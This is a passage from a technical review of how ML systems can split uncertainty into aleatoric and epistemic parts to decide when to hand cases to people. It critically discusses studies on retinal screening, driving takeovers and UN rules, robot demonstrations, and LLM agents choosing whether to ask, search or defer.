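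Maganti combined each score with three policies. The global policy hands over every pixel above a single cutoff. The adaptive policy hands over the most uncertain quarter of the pixels in each image. The confidence-aware policy multiplies the uncertainty by 1 − *c*, where *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5| and *p* is the average predicted probability of a vessel, and then applies a single cutoff. Before any handovers, the error rate was 6.58% with dropout and 6.40% with flips and rotations. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

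| Score | Policy | Pixels handed over | Error rate on the rest | Share of errors handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Global | 33.4% | 4.84% | 51% |
| Dropout | Adaptive | 25.0% | 3.79% | 57% |
| Dropout | Confidence-aware | 10.9% | 3.37% | 54% |
| Flips and rotations | Global | 13.2% | 2.87% | 61% |
| Flips and rotations | Adaptive | 25.0% | 1.31% | 85% |
| Flips and rotations | Confidence-aware | 12.1% | 2.88% | 60% |

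With dropout, the confidence-aware policy caught slightly more errors than the global one while handing over a third as many pixels. This may be because its formula multiplies an epistemic score by total uncertainty, which keeps the system from handing over pixels where the runs vary but all support the same answer. The formula measures total uncertainty as 1 − *c*, which, when there are two possible answers, is exactly twice the probability of error (the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*). Maganti did not test the probability of error as a trigger by itself, so the experiment cannot show whether the epistemic factor added anything.

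The adaptive policy with flips and rotations cut the error rate by 79.5%. With the same score, the global policy cut it by 55.1% in the reported results while handing over about half as many pixels, although Maganti writes that it achieved only a third of the adaptive policy's reduction. Roughly one in eight of the extra pixels handed over under the adaptive policy was an error, so they are worth reviewing only if catching one error justifies reviewing about eight pixels.

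Maganti also concludes that good handovers don't require calibration, because rescaling all the probabilities doesn't change their order. This holds when a fixed share of cases is handed over, but not when the threshold is calculated from prices.

The study had only 20 test images, and Maganti chose the cutoffs using four others. No clinician took part, and in practice a person would probably review whole regions, not scattered pixels.

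### A payoff instead of a threshold

A designer can also build the threshold into training. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman, 2026) analyzes a method that works like a bet. The network divides one unit of money between the possible answers and a reserve. Money on the right answer pays *g* times the stake, the reserve keeps its value, and the rest is lost. Training maximizes the average logarithm of the money the network ends up with. In the simplest version, the system declines to answer when the reserve is larger than every stake.

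Butt and colleagues proved that *g* must lie between 1 and the number of possible answers. If *g* is below 1, even a certain win returns less than the stake, so the network should always keep everything in reserve. If *g* is greater than the number of answers, betting equally on all of them always makes a profit, so the network should never keep a reserve.

With two possible answers, we can convert the payoff *g* into a threshold like Chow's. If the more likely answer has probability *p* and the best strategy keeps a reserve, the ideal stake on that answer is (*gp* − 1)/(*g* − 1), or zero if this is negative. The system then declines whenever the probability of error exceeds (*g* − 1)/(2*g*). A payoff of 1.5 gives a threshold of about 0.17, and a payoff of about 1.43 gives the 0.15 used in earlier examples.

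For input A, the familiar shadow, "clear" has a probability of 0.70. At a payoff of 1.5, the ideal network stakes 0.10 on "clear" and keeps 0.90 in reserve, so it hands over. It does so even though all five models agree on A, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero. The method therefore responds to total uncertainty, despite the paper's title.

The real data were 266,170 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about problems with medical devices already in use, not factory inspections. The networks had to sort them into malfunctions, injuries, serious injuries and deaths. An ordinary network was 94.68% accurate. A network that could decline to answer was 97.23% accurate on the roughly 90% of reports it answered. If both networks would be about equally accurate when answering every report, the second would have misclassified about 28 of every 100 reports it handed over. A person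 would have to misclassify clearly fewer than that to justify the reviews.

Butt and colleagues also simulated defects in circuit-board soldering. Handing over about a tenth of the cases cut the error rate on the rest by 63% in an easy version of the task, but by only 19% in a hard version where the defect types overlapped more. Yet this removed about as many errors in both versions, roughly 32 per 1,000 cases in the easy one and 34 in the hard one. The percentages differ mainly because the hard version had more errors to begin with, so they are a poor measure of how much handovers help.

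The payoff also does not distinguish between mild and serious errors. Deaths account for only 1,801 of the reports, so a system that misclassified all of them would lose less than 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

### When the warning comes too late

A driver asked to take over has only the time between the warning and the hazard to do so. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested how early uncertainty can warn that a simulated car is about to leave the road. The networks learned to steer from more than 32,000 images of driving in sunny weather. The tests added rain, snow, fog and darkness, or replaced the driving network with a deliberately faulty one. The tests included 265 failures at 30 mph.

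The uncertainty score was the variance between the steering angles from several networks or dropout runs. Grewal and colleagues needed no examples of failures to set the threshold. They fitted a curve to the scores from normal driving alone and chose a cutoff that normal driving should rarely exceed. The table shows averages over the three sets of tests for warnings one, two and three seconds before failure.

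| Source of the score | Failures predicted | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98%, 95%, 83% | 39%, 38%, 34% |
| Five networks | 100%, 97%, 84% | 81%, 81%, 71% |
| Fifty networks | 100%, 99%, 84% | 100%, 100%, 89% |

Fifty networks gave false alarms at three seconds but not at one or two. Five networks need less computing power to run in a car, but only about 42% of their warnings were correct in the most extreme weather.

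This score measures only epistemic uncertainty, which suits failures that come from unfamiliar weather or poor training. It could miss a fork in the road where human drivers went left and right equally often. Every network might learn the average of the two and steer straight ahead, and because the networks agreed, there would be no warning.

At 30 mph, a car travels about 40 meters in three seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² would stop it in about 22 meters, so a three-second warning leaves room to stop if the car can stay in its lane while it brakes. But three seconds is very little time for a person to look up from a phone, understand the road and take the wheel. A trigger can therefore predict most failures and still come too late for a handover.

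An earlier, weaker warning might help. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, ran an online simulation with 60 people in which some scenarios included an alert about the system's uncertainty before the takeover request. With the alert, participants rated their notice time and preparedness higher and better understood why the system was asking them to take over. The alert made switching tasks only modestly easier, and switching remained hard for very distracted people. Because the study was online, participants' feeling of being prepared is weak evidence that they would take over safely on a road.

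A car that gives both signals needs two thresholds. The alert can have the lower one, because an unnecessary alert does less harm than an unnecessary takeover. The alert also has to come early enough to be useful, and the three-second warnings in the simulator would come too late.

### What the UN rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Britain still approves such vehicles under this regulation, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. When the system issues a takeover request, it must keep driving and make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop. The manoeuvre normally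 begins no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, but it may begin at once after a severe failure of the vehicle or the system. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve itself.

For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the handover request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 meters in 10 seconds and another 160 while braking at 4 m/s², the usual limit for this manoeuvre, so the request must come more than 500 meters ahead if the car does not slow down first. For an unexpected event, the system must make the request as soon as it detects the event.

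The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is able to take over. The system must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver at once, and it must request a takeover if the warning continues for 15 seconds. It must also request one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. In these cases, the driver's state triggers the request, regardless of the model's uncertainty about the road.

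The rules for driver assistance are different because the driver never hands over responsibility. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the driver is expected to be in control at all times, so an alert reminds them of a duty they already have.

A broader regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The vote was on June 24, 2026, so it cannot take effect before late December. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, including during transitions and when the system falls back to a safe state. The parallel global rules also cover vehicles with no one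 to take over (AUTOCRYPT, *The UN GTR for ADS*), so a safe stop in those vehicles cannot depend on a person's reply.

### How frequent alarms wear down attention

Grewal and colleagues set the threshold for the five-network system to allow one false alarm per 1,000 checks. If each check covers one second of normal driving, this produces 3.6 false alarms an hour. The threshold for dropout allows one in 100, which produces 36 an hour. If a real failure occurs once in 1,000 hours, even a driver with the stricter system gets about 3,600 false alarms for each real failure. People who keep finding nothing wrong have good reason to respond more slowly or dismiss the alarm without looking.

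The same effect can make extra reviews harmful in screening. In the example with 300 patients above the threshold, suppose 40 of the 200 patients with the highest scores have the disease, as do 6 of the other 100. If reviewers see only the 200 and find 95% of the disease, they miss 2 cases and the system clears the 6 in the other group. Those 8 misses cost 400 units and the reviews cost another 400, for a total of 800.

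If the program finds time for all 300 reviews and the reviewers remain just as careful, the total falls to 715. But if the heavier load lowers their detection rate to 90%, the total rises to 830. The program then does worse with more reviews, even though each added patient was above the 4% threshold. That threshold is based on the assumption that reviewing one patient does not affect the care given to the next.

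A designer should therefore measure how well people perform at the alarm rate they will face. If performance drops, the designer can raise the threshold, but this lets more errors through. Improving the score, or combining repeated alarms about the same problem into one, can reduce interruptions without letting more errors through.

### Signs that a threshold has gone stale

A threshold can stop working when the patients, cameras, roads or model change. The number of handovers is the easiest thing to monitor, and a sudden change in it is a reason to investigate. But a steady number is weak evidence that the threshold still works. A fixed referral rate keeps the number constant by design, so a program that uses one should monitor the score at the cutoff instead.

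Maganti's experiments with degraded images show that a handover policy can fail without any change in the workload. With slight noise and blur, the chance that a wrong pixel scored higher than a correct one fell from 0.765 to 0.648. The adaptive policy still handed over the same share of each image, but it cut the error rate by only 7.9%, down from 45.6%. Maganti recommends checking this chance on a small labeled sample and flagging whole images instead of pixels if it is below about 0.70.

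The ranking held up much better on retinal images from two other datasets, where the chance was 0.846 and 0.835, compared with 0.850 on the original kind of image. But the network's vessel maps became less accurate, so a program with a cost-based threshold would still need to recheck its probabilities.

Missed cases are the hardest errors to see, because nobody reviews the cases that the system clears. The program should send a random sample of those cases to a person, with extra cases from just below the threshold. If 200 patients with scores between 3% and 4% include 20 with the disease, instead of the expected 7 or so, the threshold needs correcting.

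Records of what people do after a handover are also useful but can be ambiguous. If reviewers used to change 12% of the system's answers and now change 4%, the system may have improved, or the reviewers may have begun to approve its answers without looking. Including some cases whose correct answers are already known can show which is true. For vehicles, similar records show how long drivers take to respond and how many takeover requests end in an automatic stop. The new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform in use, according to UN News.

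Each record should include the model version and the threshold in force at the time. After an update, a score of 4% may correspond to a different rate of disease, so the old cutoff needs rechecking before the system uses it to clear patients.

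## Separating the sources to find faults and collect data

A handover settles only one case, and a similar one may arrive the next day. If each handover counts as 0.15 errors, a fleet that hands over 1,000 familiar shadows like input A every month incurs the equivalent of 150 errors a month until something changes. The unfamiliar shape in input B adds the same amount if it is equally common. Total uncertainty was enough to decide both handovers, but making them unnecessary requires knowing the source of the uncertainty, because a remedy that works for A may do nothing for B.

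### Matching the remedy to the cause

All five models give A a 0.30 chance of an obstacle, so training them on more images of the same kind would leave the fleet with the same 1,000 handovers. The models need more information about each scene. A radar that perfectly identified the scenes with an obstacle would save the full 0.15 per case.

For B, training is worth considering. Learning which prediction is right would lower the expected loss per case from 0.15 to 0.072. The calculation is the same as for the query to a remote server, but without the 0.02 added for querying. At 1,000 cases a month, training would save the equivalent of 78 errors a month, and the operator can weigh that against the cost of labels and retraining.

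| System | If the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric | If it is mostly epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Retake a blurred photograph or order another test | Label images from the new camera or patient group and retrain |
| Driving | Add a sensor or slow down for a closer view | Record the missing scenes, and avoid those roads until then |
| Robot | Improve the camera's view of the object | Demonstrate the unfamiliar task |
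| Language-model agent | Ask the user what they meant | Look up the missing fact |

*A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020) notes that developers can reduce a vehicle's uncertainty in unknown situations by adding data or by adjusting its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. Narrowing the domain, for example by excluding certain roads, requires no learning and takes effect at once, but it makes the vehicle less useful.

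One remedy can also require the other. A model has to learn to use a new sensor's readings, so anyone who buys the radar for A should budget for training data as well.

### Logging both parts and reviewing them in batches

The split between the two sources in a single case is weak evidence of what caused the uncertainty, but a pattern across many cases can reveal a fault. A team could look for such patterns as follows.

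1. Record every case, including those the system keeps. Store each model's prediction along with the total and its two parts, so that the team can recompute the split later with a different measure.
2. Add the person's answer, any information they had that the system lacked, and the true outcome if it becomes known.
3. Every week or month, group the cases by anything that might explain the trouble, such as the camera, the site, the weather or the patient's history. For each group, calculate the error rate, the number of handovers and the average of each part.
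4. Begin with the groups whose errors and handovers cost the most in total. Look through a sample of their cases, and use the larger part to choose a remedy to try first.
5. Try the remedy on a small share of the group, and check whether the part it targets falls and the errors fall with it.

An eye clinic might find that one camera produces 400 of the month's 600 referrals, most of them with high aleatoric uncertainty. A technician can retake 40 of the photographs. If the uncertainty and the errors fall, the focus or the lens was probably at fault. If neither changes, the eyes may lie on the border between two grades of disease, and retaking the other 360 would not help. Another 90 referrals, with high epistemic uncertainty, might come from patients who have had laser treatment. The team can label half of those, retrain the model and test it on the other half.

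The trial in step 5 matters because the estimates can attribute uncertainty to the wrong source. The cases that were not handed over matter because a log of handovers alone would miss confident errors, such as most of the diseased eyes that Mardhani's model called healthy on an unfamiliar dataset.

### Which cases to label

Labels are often the most expensive part of retraining, especially when a doctor has to provide them. Active learning means choosing the new cases whose labels will improve the model most. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) recommends labeling cases with high epistemic uncertainty and calls it inefficient to concentrate on those with high aleatoric uncertainty.

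We can check this advice by calculating how much one label is expected to reveal about which of the five models is right. For B, there is a 60% chance that a low prediction is right and a 40% chance that a high one is, which amounts to 0.971 bits of uncertainty. If the label turns out to be "obstacle", which has a probability of 0.30, the high predictions become 96% likely and 0.242 bits remain. If it turns out to be "clear", the low predictions become 84% likely and 0.634 bits remain. The label is therefore expected to provide

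0.971 − (0.30 × 0.242 + 0.70 × 0.634) = 0.454 bits.

This is the mutual information for B, the epistemic part of its entropy. A label for A is expected to provide 0 bits, because every model gave the same prediction, so neither answer makes any model more credible than the others.

Inputs A and B both have a total uncertainty of 0.881 bits, so a team that ranks cases by the total would choose between them at random. If they are equally common, half of the labels would go to A and would not improve the models. Even more labels would be wasted if the fleet often met a familiar input with an even chance of an obstacle, because its total is 1 bit and the team would label it before B.

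Each additional label for B is worth less. The second is expected to provide only 0.234 bits, because the first already gives strong evidence about which model is right. A batch of labels should therefore cover many different unfamiliar inputs instead of repeats of one. The expected information of zero for A depends on the assumption that one of the five models is right. If the true rate of obstacles were 10%, labels would reveal a mistake that all five share, so it is still worth labeling a small random sample of familiar cases as a check.

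Hofman and colleagues tested which measure of epistemic uncertainty is best for choosing images to label. They used six sets of small images, including handwritten digits, clothing and medical scans. On the digits, the network began with 100 labeled images, and in each of 50 rounds it received labels for the 100 images with the highest uncertainty scores. Scoring images by the epistemic part of the probability of error took the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy, fewer than scoring by mutual information or the squared-penalty version.

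They explain that with this measure, no labels go to cases where learning more would only refine the odds. But refined odds can matter to a system that can hand over to a human. Suppose the models give an obstacle probabilities of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.40 and 0.40. They all favor "clear", so the measure is zero, yet with a handover threshold of 0.15, the vehicle should keep the case if 0.02 is right and hand it over if 0.40 is. A designer can account for this by including handover among the possible decisions when calculating the value of a label.

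The test compared epistemic measures only with each other, so it helps a team choose among them but does not measure how many labels they save compared with total uncertainty.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A team may also want to detect something new, such as a different camera, before it has any labels for the new data. Hofman and colleagues trained models on one collection of images and then mixed in images from another. The table gives the chance that a random unfamiliar image had a higher epistemic score than a random familiar one. The columns give the epistemic parts of the entropy, the squared penalty and the probability of error.

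| Familiar images and method | Unfamiliar images | Entropy | Squared | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten everyday categories, five networks | 100 other categories | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Ten everyday categories, five networks | House numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| ImageNet, dropout | House numbers | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet, dropout | Images chosen to fool networks | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.550 |
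| Food, dropout | House numbers | 0.971 | 0.785 | 0.934 |

The epistemic part of the entropy, mutual information, was best at detecting new inputs in all 23 combinations of images and methods tested. It registers disagreement even when the answer stays the same, which helps here because such disagreement is still a sign that the models have not seen this kind of input. The best measure for detecting new inputs therefore differs from the best one for choosing labels, and a team can use both if its log stores every model's prediction.

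At 0.86, a familiar image outranks an unfamiliar one in about one comparison out of seven. If unfamiliar images are rare, most high-scoring images may be familiar. A rise in the average score for a site or camera is a more reliable signal than one high score. Hofman and colleagues also warn that the ranking of the measures may depend on how the new images differ from the old ones. Here too they compared only epistemic measures, so the results do not show that mutual information detects unfamiliar inputs better than total uncertainty.

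### Unpredictable drivers and missing roads

A study of traffic data shows what a batch review can find. In *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained seven networks on drone recordings of traffic. The networks predicted where a vehicle would be in three seconds, given a map and one second of movement by that vehicle and its neighbors. Li and colleagues used the entropy split to look for cases where one part was high.

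Li and colleagues describe three cases with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. In the first, a vehicle could turn left or continue, and the drone could not see the turn signal that would have shown which. In the second, a driver was making a U-turn behind a large vehicle, and the path depended on the driver's skill. In the third, a car traveling at 79 km/h was approaching a much slower one in the next lane and might or might not pass it. They conclude that turn signal data would help in the first case but that extra sensors would not help in the other two. A high aleatoric score can therefore rule out collecting more of the same recordings, but someone still has to look at the cases to find out whether any new sensor would help.

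High epistemic uncertainty came mostly from vehicles approaching a highway exit at high speed. The training data contained no exits and few vehicles traveling faster than 36 km/h. Some of the networks predicted that the vehicle would leave the road. The correlation between speed and epistemic uncertainty was 0.711 at locations missing from the training data, compared with less than 0.3 at familiar ones. In slow traffic, epistemic uncertainty stayed low even at new locations, because the surrounding vehicles left the driver few choices. A team collecting more data should therefore record fast traffic near exits, since recording exits at all hours would add a lot of congestion that the networks can already handle.

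Li and colleagues also suggest that more complex models would be only slightly more accurate in familiar situations unless they receive other kinds of data. They propose these remedies as ideas for later work, so the study identifies possible improvements but doesn't show how much each would help.

### Finding unknown hazards under ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard for this kind of search, ISO 21448. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a driving function is inadequate for the situation, for example when an object detector misclassifies a cyclist. Developers cannot rule out these hazards through specification alone, because such a complex system cannot feasibly be specified completely, as *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) points out.

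The standard sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether developers know about them. According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), identifying a hazard moves it from "unknown unsafe" to "known unsafe", and mitigating it moves it to "known safe". Epistemic uncertainty can help identify hazards because it can flag a situation before anyone has thought of it or before it has caused a crash. Developers can then mitigate the hazard by retraining the model or narrowing the operational design domain.

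In *Uncertainty as a Criterion for SOTIF Evaluation of Deep Learning Models*, Suk and Kim (2024) tried this on a model that predicts the paths of other road users. Because a car has limited computing power and time, they used a method that needs only one pass through the network. In data from the CARLA driving simulator, the epistemic score exposed the model's weaknesses in unknown and potentially hazardous scenarios, which led to extra training.

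They propose the score as a complement to existing checks, which seems right. A situation where the model is confidently wrong has a low score and stays in the "unknown unsafe" group. The score also does not measure risk, because it does not reflect how often a situation occurs or how much harm it could do. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) address risk in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* by breaking the overall risk into parts that developers can test against numerical limits.

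### Sorting cases into four groups

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses the epistemic and aleatoric scores directly to decide who handles each restaurant review. Its model first estimates a few concepts that people can understand, such as whether the review praises the service, and then uses them to classify the review as positive, neutral or negative. Epistemic uncertainty is the variance between five small networks that estimate the concepts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from a separate output trained to predict where human annotators would disagree or answer "unknown".

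They divided the reviews at the median of each score and proposed an action for each group.

| Proposed action | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the model | Low | Low | 78.8% |
| Collect training data | High | Low | 56.6% |
| Send to human review | Low | High | 85.7% |
| Abstain | High | High | 65.3% |

The model was right most often on the "review" group, which the scheme in the table hands over to a person. If a handover counts as 0.15 errors, a trigger based on these error rates would do almost the opposite. It would leave the "review" group to the model, because its error rate of 14.3% is just under 15%, and hand over the "trust" group, which has an error rate of 21.2%.

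This can happen because the aleatoric score in this study measures disagreement between people, not the model's chance of error. One review in the "review" group reads only "Disappointing." The model correctly calls it negative, but annotators can't tell what disappointed the customer. Mukherjee and colleagues send such reviews to a person because users may reasonably disagree with the majority label. That makes sense when the disagreement itself matters, as it might for a moderator judging an insult, even if the model doesn't need correcting.

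The "collect training data" group fits the theory better. A typical review in this group praises the lobster macaroni but complains about the service. Any reader can understand it, but the model had seen few reviews with mixed opinions. Some errors in this group persisted after Mukherjee and colleagues corrected the concepts, and they attribute these errors partly to wrong labels and conflicting annotation guidelines. A team should therefore check its existing labels before paying for more.

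The aleatoric score also depends on having records of disagreement. Its correlation with the rate of "unknown" answers was 0.785 in one version of the model but only 0.356 without the specially trained output. The correlation between epistemic uncertainty and errors was weaker, at 0.287.

Mukherjee and colleagues also recommend spending a limited annotation budget on the concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty. This need not contradict the calculation for A and B, because in their experiment a corrected concept replaced the model's estimate for that one review and did not train the model. Similarly, giving the vehicle a radar reading for A would help with that scene but not with later ones. The size of the benefit is also doubtful. They report that correcting five concepts raised accuracy on a set of movie reviews by 19.1 percentage points, but their models were already about 90%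 accurate on those reviews, so that gain would put accuracy above 100%.

### Choosing demonstrations for a robot

Robots learn many tasks from demonstrations, which take people time to record. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) used epistemic uncertainty to choose which demonstrations to request for a simulated robot arm doing household tasks. A network called the policy chooses the arm's movements based on camera images, a written instruction and the arm's position.

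Their score needs only one policy instead of an ensemble. The policy converts each observation into a list of numbers, and the score measures how far these numbers are from those of the training demonstrations. With a single demonstration at distance *d*, it would be

*u* = 1 − exp(−*d*²/ℓ²)/(1 + λ),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades and λ is a small constant. With λ = 0.001, the score is about 0.001 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and almost 1 at three times that distance. A new demonstration therefore lowers the score for its own situation and for similar ones as soon as the team adds it.

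In each of 15 rounds, the robot requested five demonstrations and then trained on them. With random requests, it ended with a success rate of 54.7%, averaged over three runs. With the new score, it reached 65.7%, and with two scores that required a second policy, it reached 61.9% and 64.4%. The new score took about one minute of computing per round, compared with about 44 minutes for each of the other two scores.

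The new score beat random requests partly because it avoided repeats. Requests could return demonstrations that the robot already had, so the 75 random requests produced only about 46 new ones, while the new score produced 75. A rule that forbade repeats might have closed some of the gap. Keller and colleagues also found that the number of demonstrations for each task predicted the robot's success on that task at least as well as any of the uncertainty scores. A team with a fixed list of tasks should try this count first. The count doesn't help with an unseen task or a changed scene, but a score based on the observation still works in those cases.

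The study also shows how separate scores can help locate a fault. Keller and colleagues gave each camera, the instruction and the arm's position its own score. When they heavily reworded the instruction, its score distinguished the changed inputs from the originals perfectly, while the other scores did no better than chance. A technician who saw this pattern would know to check the wording rather than the cameras.

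Finally, they used the scores to hand difficult situations to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human. It received the same inputs but had trained on more demonstrations, so it resembles the kind of person for whom an epistemic trigger is the right choice. On a scale where random handovers score 0 and perfect hindsight scores 1, the new score achieved 0.50. A score based on the spread of the robot's planned movements, which is mainly aleatoric, achieved 0.29. The plain count of demonstrations did at least as well as either, at 0.52. Within a single task, none of the scores was much better than chance at picking the situations to hand over.

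### When a language-model agent should ask, look something up or defer

In most of the examples so far, the source of the uncertainty matters after the handover, but for a language-model agent it can change what the agent should do next. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that an agent should ask the user when a request is ambiguous, and search or defer to someone else when it is missing a fact. A search cannot reveal what the user meant, and asking the user wastes their time if they do not know the fact either.

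Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at Luigi's, but there are two restaurants called Luigi's. Past bookings suggest a 70% chance that the user means the one downtown. Another user wants a table before a concert, and the agent is 70% sure when the concert starts. The user doesn't know the time, but the concert hall's website lists it. Asking the user a question is as bad as 0.05 errors, searching is as bad as 0.01, and handing the task to a human assistant is as bad as 0.15, including any mistakes the assistant makes.

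| Action | Two restaurants | Unknown start time |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ask the user | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Search | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Hand over to the assistant | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The total uncertainty is 0.30 in both cases. This is enough to conclude that the agent should not act on its guess, but not that it should ask in one case and search in the other. A system that chose only between acting and handing over would incur a loss of 0.15 each time, while the best actions have losses of 0.05 and 0.01.

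This limits the rule that a system should hand over on total uncertainty regardless of its cause. When the cause determines which alternative will work, the agent has to compare the expected loss of each option, and total uncertainty gives only the expected loss of acting now (the first row of the table).

Lin and colleagues describe a proposal to make this comparison directly by estimating how much each possible intervention would improve the result compared with carrying on. Two tasks can be equally likely to fail even when one needs only a quick question and the other can no longer be rescued. Chow's rule is the special case in which the agent has one alternative with a fixed payoff.

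An agent can also use the calculation for labels to choose its questions. It estimates how much each question would reveal, on average, about what the user wants, and asks the most informative one if the answer is worth the interruption. Asking which Luigi's the user means would reveal 0.881 bits, the entropy of a 70–30 choice, while asking whether they want to sit outside would reveal nothing about which restaurant they mean.

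*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes an agent that decides at every step whether to ask the user, check the facts or act. To decide, it lists several possible interpretations of the user's goal and separates the uncertainty caused by the goal's ambiguity from the uncertainty that would remain if the goal were clear. Some confirmations, such as those required by a company's policy, happen regardless of the uncertainty, so the method counts them as ordinary actions.

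A designer who borrows a formula from an ensemble can end up measuring a different kind of uncertainty, which needs a different remedy. Disagreement among an ensemble's models is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. But when one model chooses different actions for different interpretations of a request, the disagreement reflects ambiguity, which is aleatoric given the words the user wrote.

Some uncertainty also comes from the agent's tools. If two websites list different start times for the concert, the agent may need to check a third source or repeat the search. Lin and colleagues classify tool uncertainty separately because it looks like noise at that step, but the agent can often reduce it with another action. If an earlier misreading has affected later steps in the plan, the agent may have to go back and replan.

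Designers should test whether a score leads to the right response, as well as whether it predicts failure. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) provides a setup suited to both tests, because its agent reports several uncertainty signals with each action and its test tasks have separate labels for whether the agent succeeded and whether the instructions left something out. A signal that predicts failure but not incomplete instructions may be a good reason to stop, but it is a poor reason to ask the user for clarification.

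Deferring to a person makes sense when neither a question nor a search is likely to help and the person is more likely to get it right. If the user in the restaurant example is unreachable, a search costs 0.31 and the assistant costs 0.15, so the agent should hand over before it pays a non-refundable deposit. As Lin and colleagues note, a handover usually achieves most before the agent takes an irreversible step, so even an accurate warning has little value after the payment.

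## How far the two sources can be told apart

All the remedies above depend on separating the two sources correctly. An eye clinic that replaces a camera because of high aleatoric scores will waste its money if those scores reflect a lack of training data. Several research groups have tested whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates each respond to the source they are named after, with mixed results.

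### Two estimates that rank cases almost alike

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 methods of estimating uncertainty and tested them on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Twelve give a spread of predictions for each image, so the entropy split applies to them. For each of the twelve, Mucsányi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both rank the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

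On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. A team that used these scores to sort its cases into "noisy" and "unfamiliar" would find few cases that ranked high on one score and low on the other.

Some correlation between the two sources is natural. ImageNet contains fewer training images of the kinds people find ambiguous, so ambiguous images also tend to be unfamiliar to the model. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a rank correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the way total uncertainty is split. But they got that figure by comparing disagreement among human annotators with a model's epistemic estimate. Noise in both measures lowers the correlation between them, so the natural level could be higher.

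Mucsányi and colleagues also found two scores with a rank correlation of only 0.15. One came from an ordinary network, and the other was the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score was the best at recognizing degraded images and was unrelated to disagreement among annotators, as an epistemic score should be. However, it was the only method they had trained specifically to recognize that level of degradation, and its advantage disappeared at the next level. It was also the worst score for finding errors on ordinary images, so it could support a handover trigger but not replace one.

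### Changing one source at a time

A high correlation does not prove that the split has failed. If a fleet's night scenes are both blurrier and rarer than its day scenes, perfect estimates of the two sources would both rise at night. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) prove in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that whenever the true sources are correlated, valid estimates of them must be too. Paplhám and colleagues agree that a high correlation may simply reflect the data.

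De Jong and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, which is to accept a method that reports total uncertainty under both names. Both of its estimates would respond to noise and to missing data, so it would pass any test that checked only for those responses. They therefore propose an orthogonality test, which changes one source while holding the other fixed and checks that only the matching estimate changes.

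The test has two experiments. In one, the researchers give wrong labels to a growing share of the training examples, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. In the other, they train on smaller and smaller parts of the data, which adds epistemic uncertainty. Accuracy falls in both, and they measure how closely each estimate follows the rise in errors. Write *r* for the correlation between an average estimate and the error rate. The disentanglement error is then

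¼ ( |*r*(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |*r*(epistemic, less data) − 1| + |*r*(aleatoric, less data)| + |*r*(epistemic, noise)| ).

A perfect split scores 0. If a method reported the total as its estimate of each source, and the total followed the errors exactly, all four correlations would be 1 and the score would be 0.5. Any method that scores 0.5 or more therefore does no better on this measure than one that does not split the total.

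De Jong and colleagues tested four ways of producing separate predictions, using photographs, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wine and recordings of brain activity. The entropy split had average scores between 0.36 and 0.46, so it contained some information but was far from separating the two sources cleanly. An alternative split, in which the network predicts its own noise, scored between 0.51 and 0.73.

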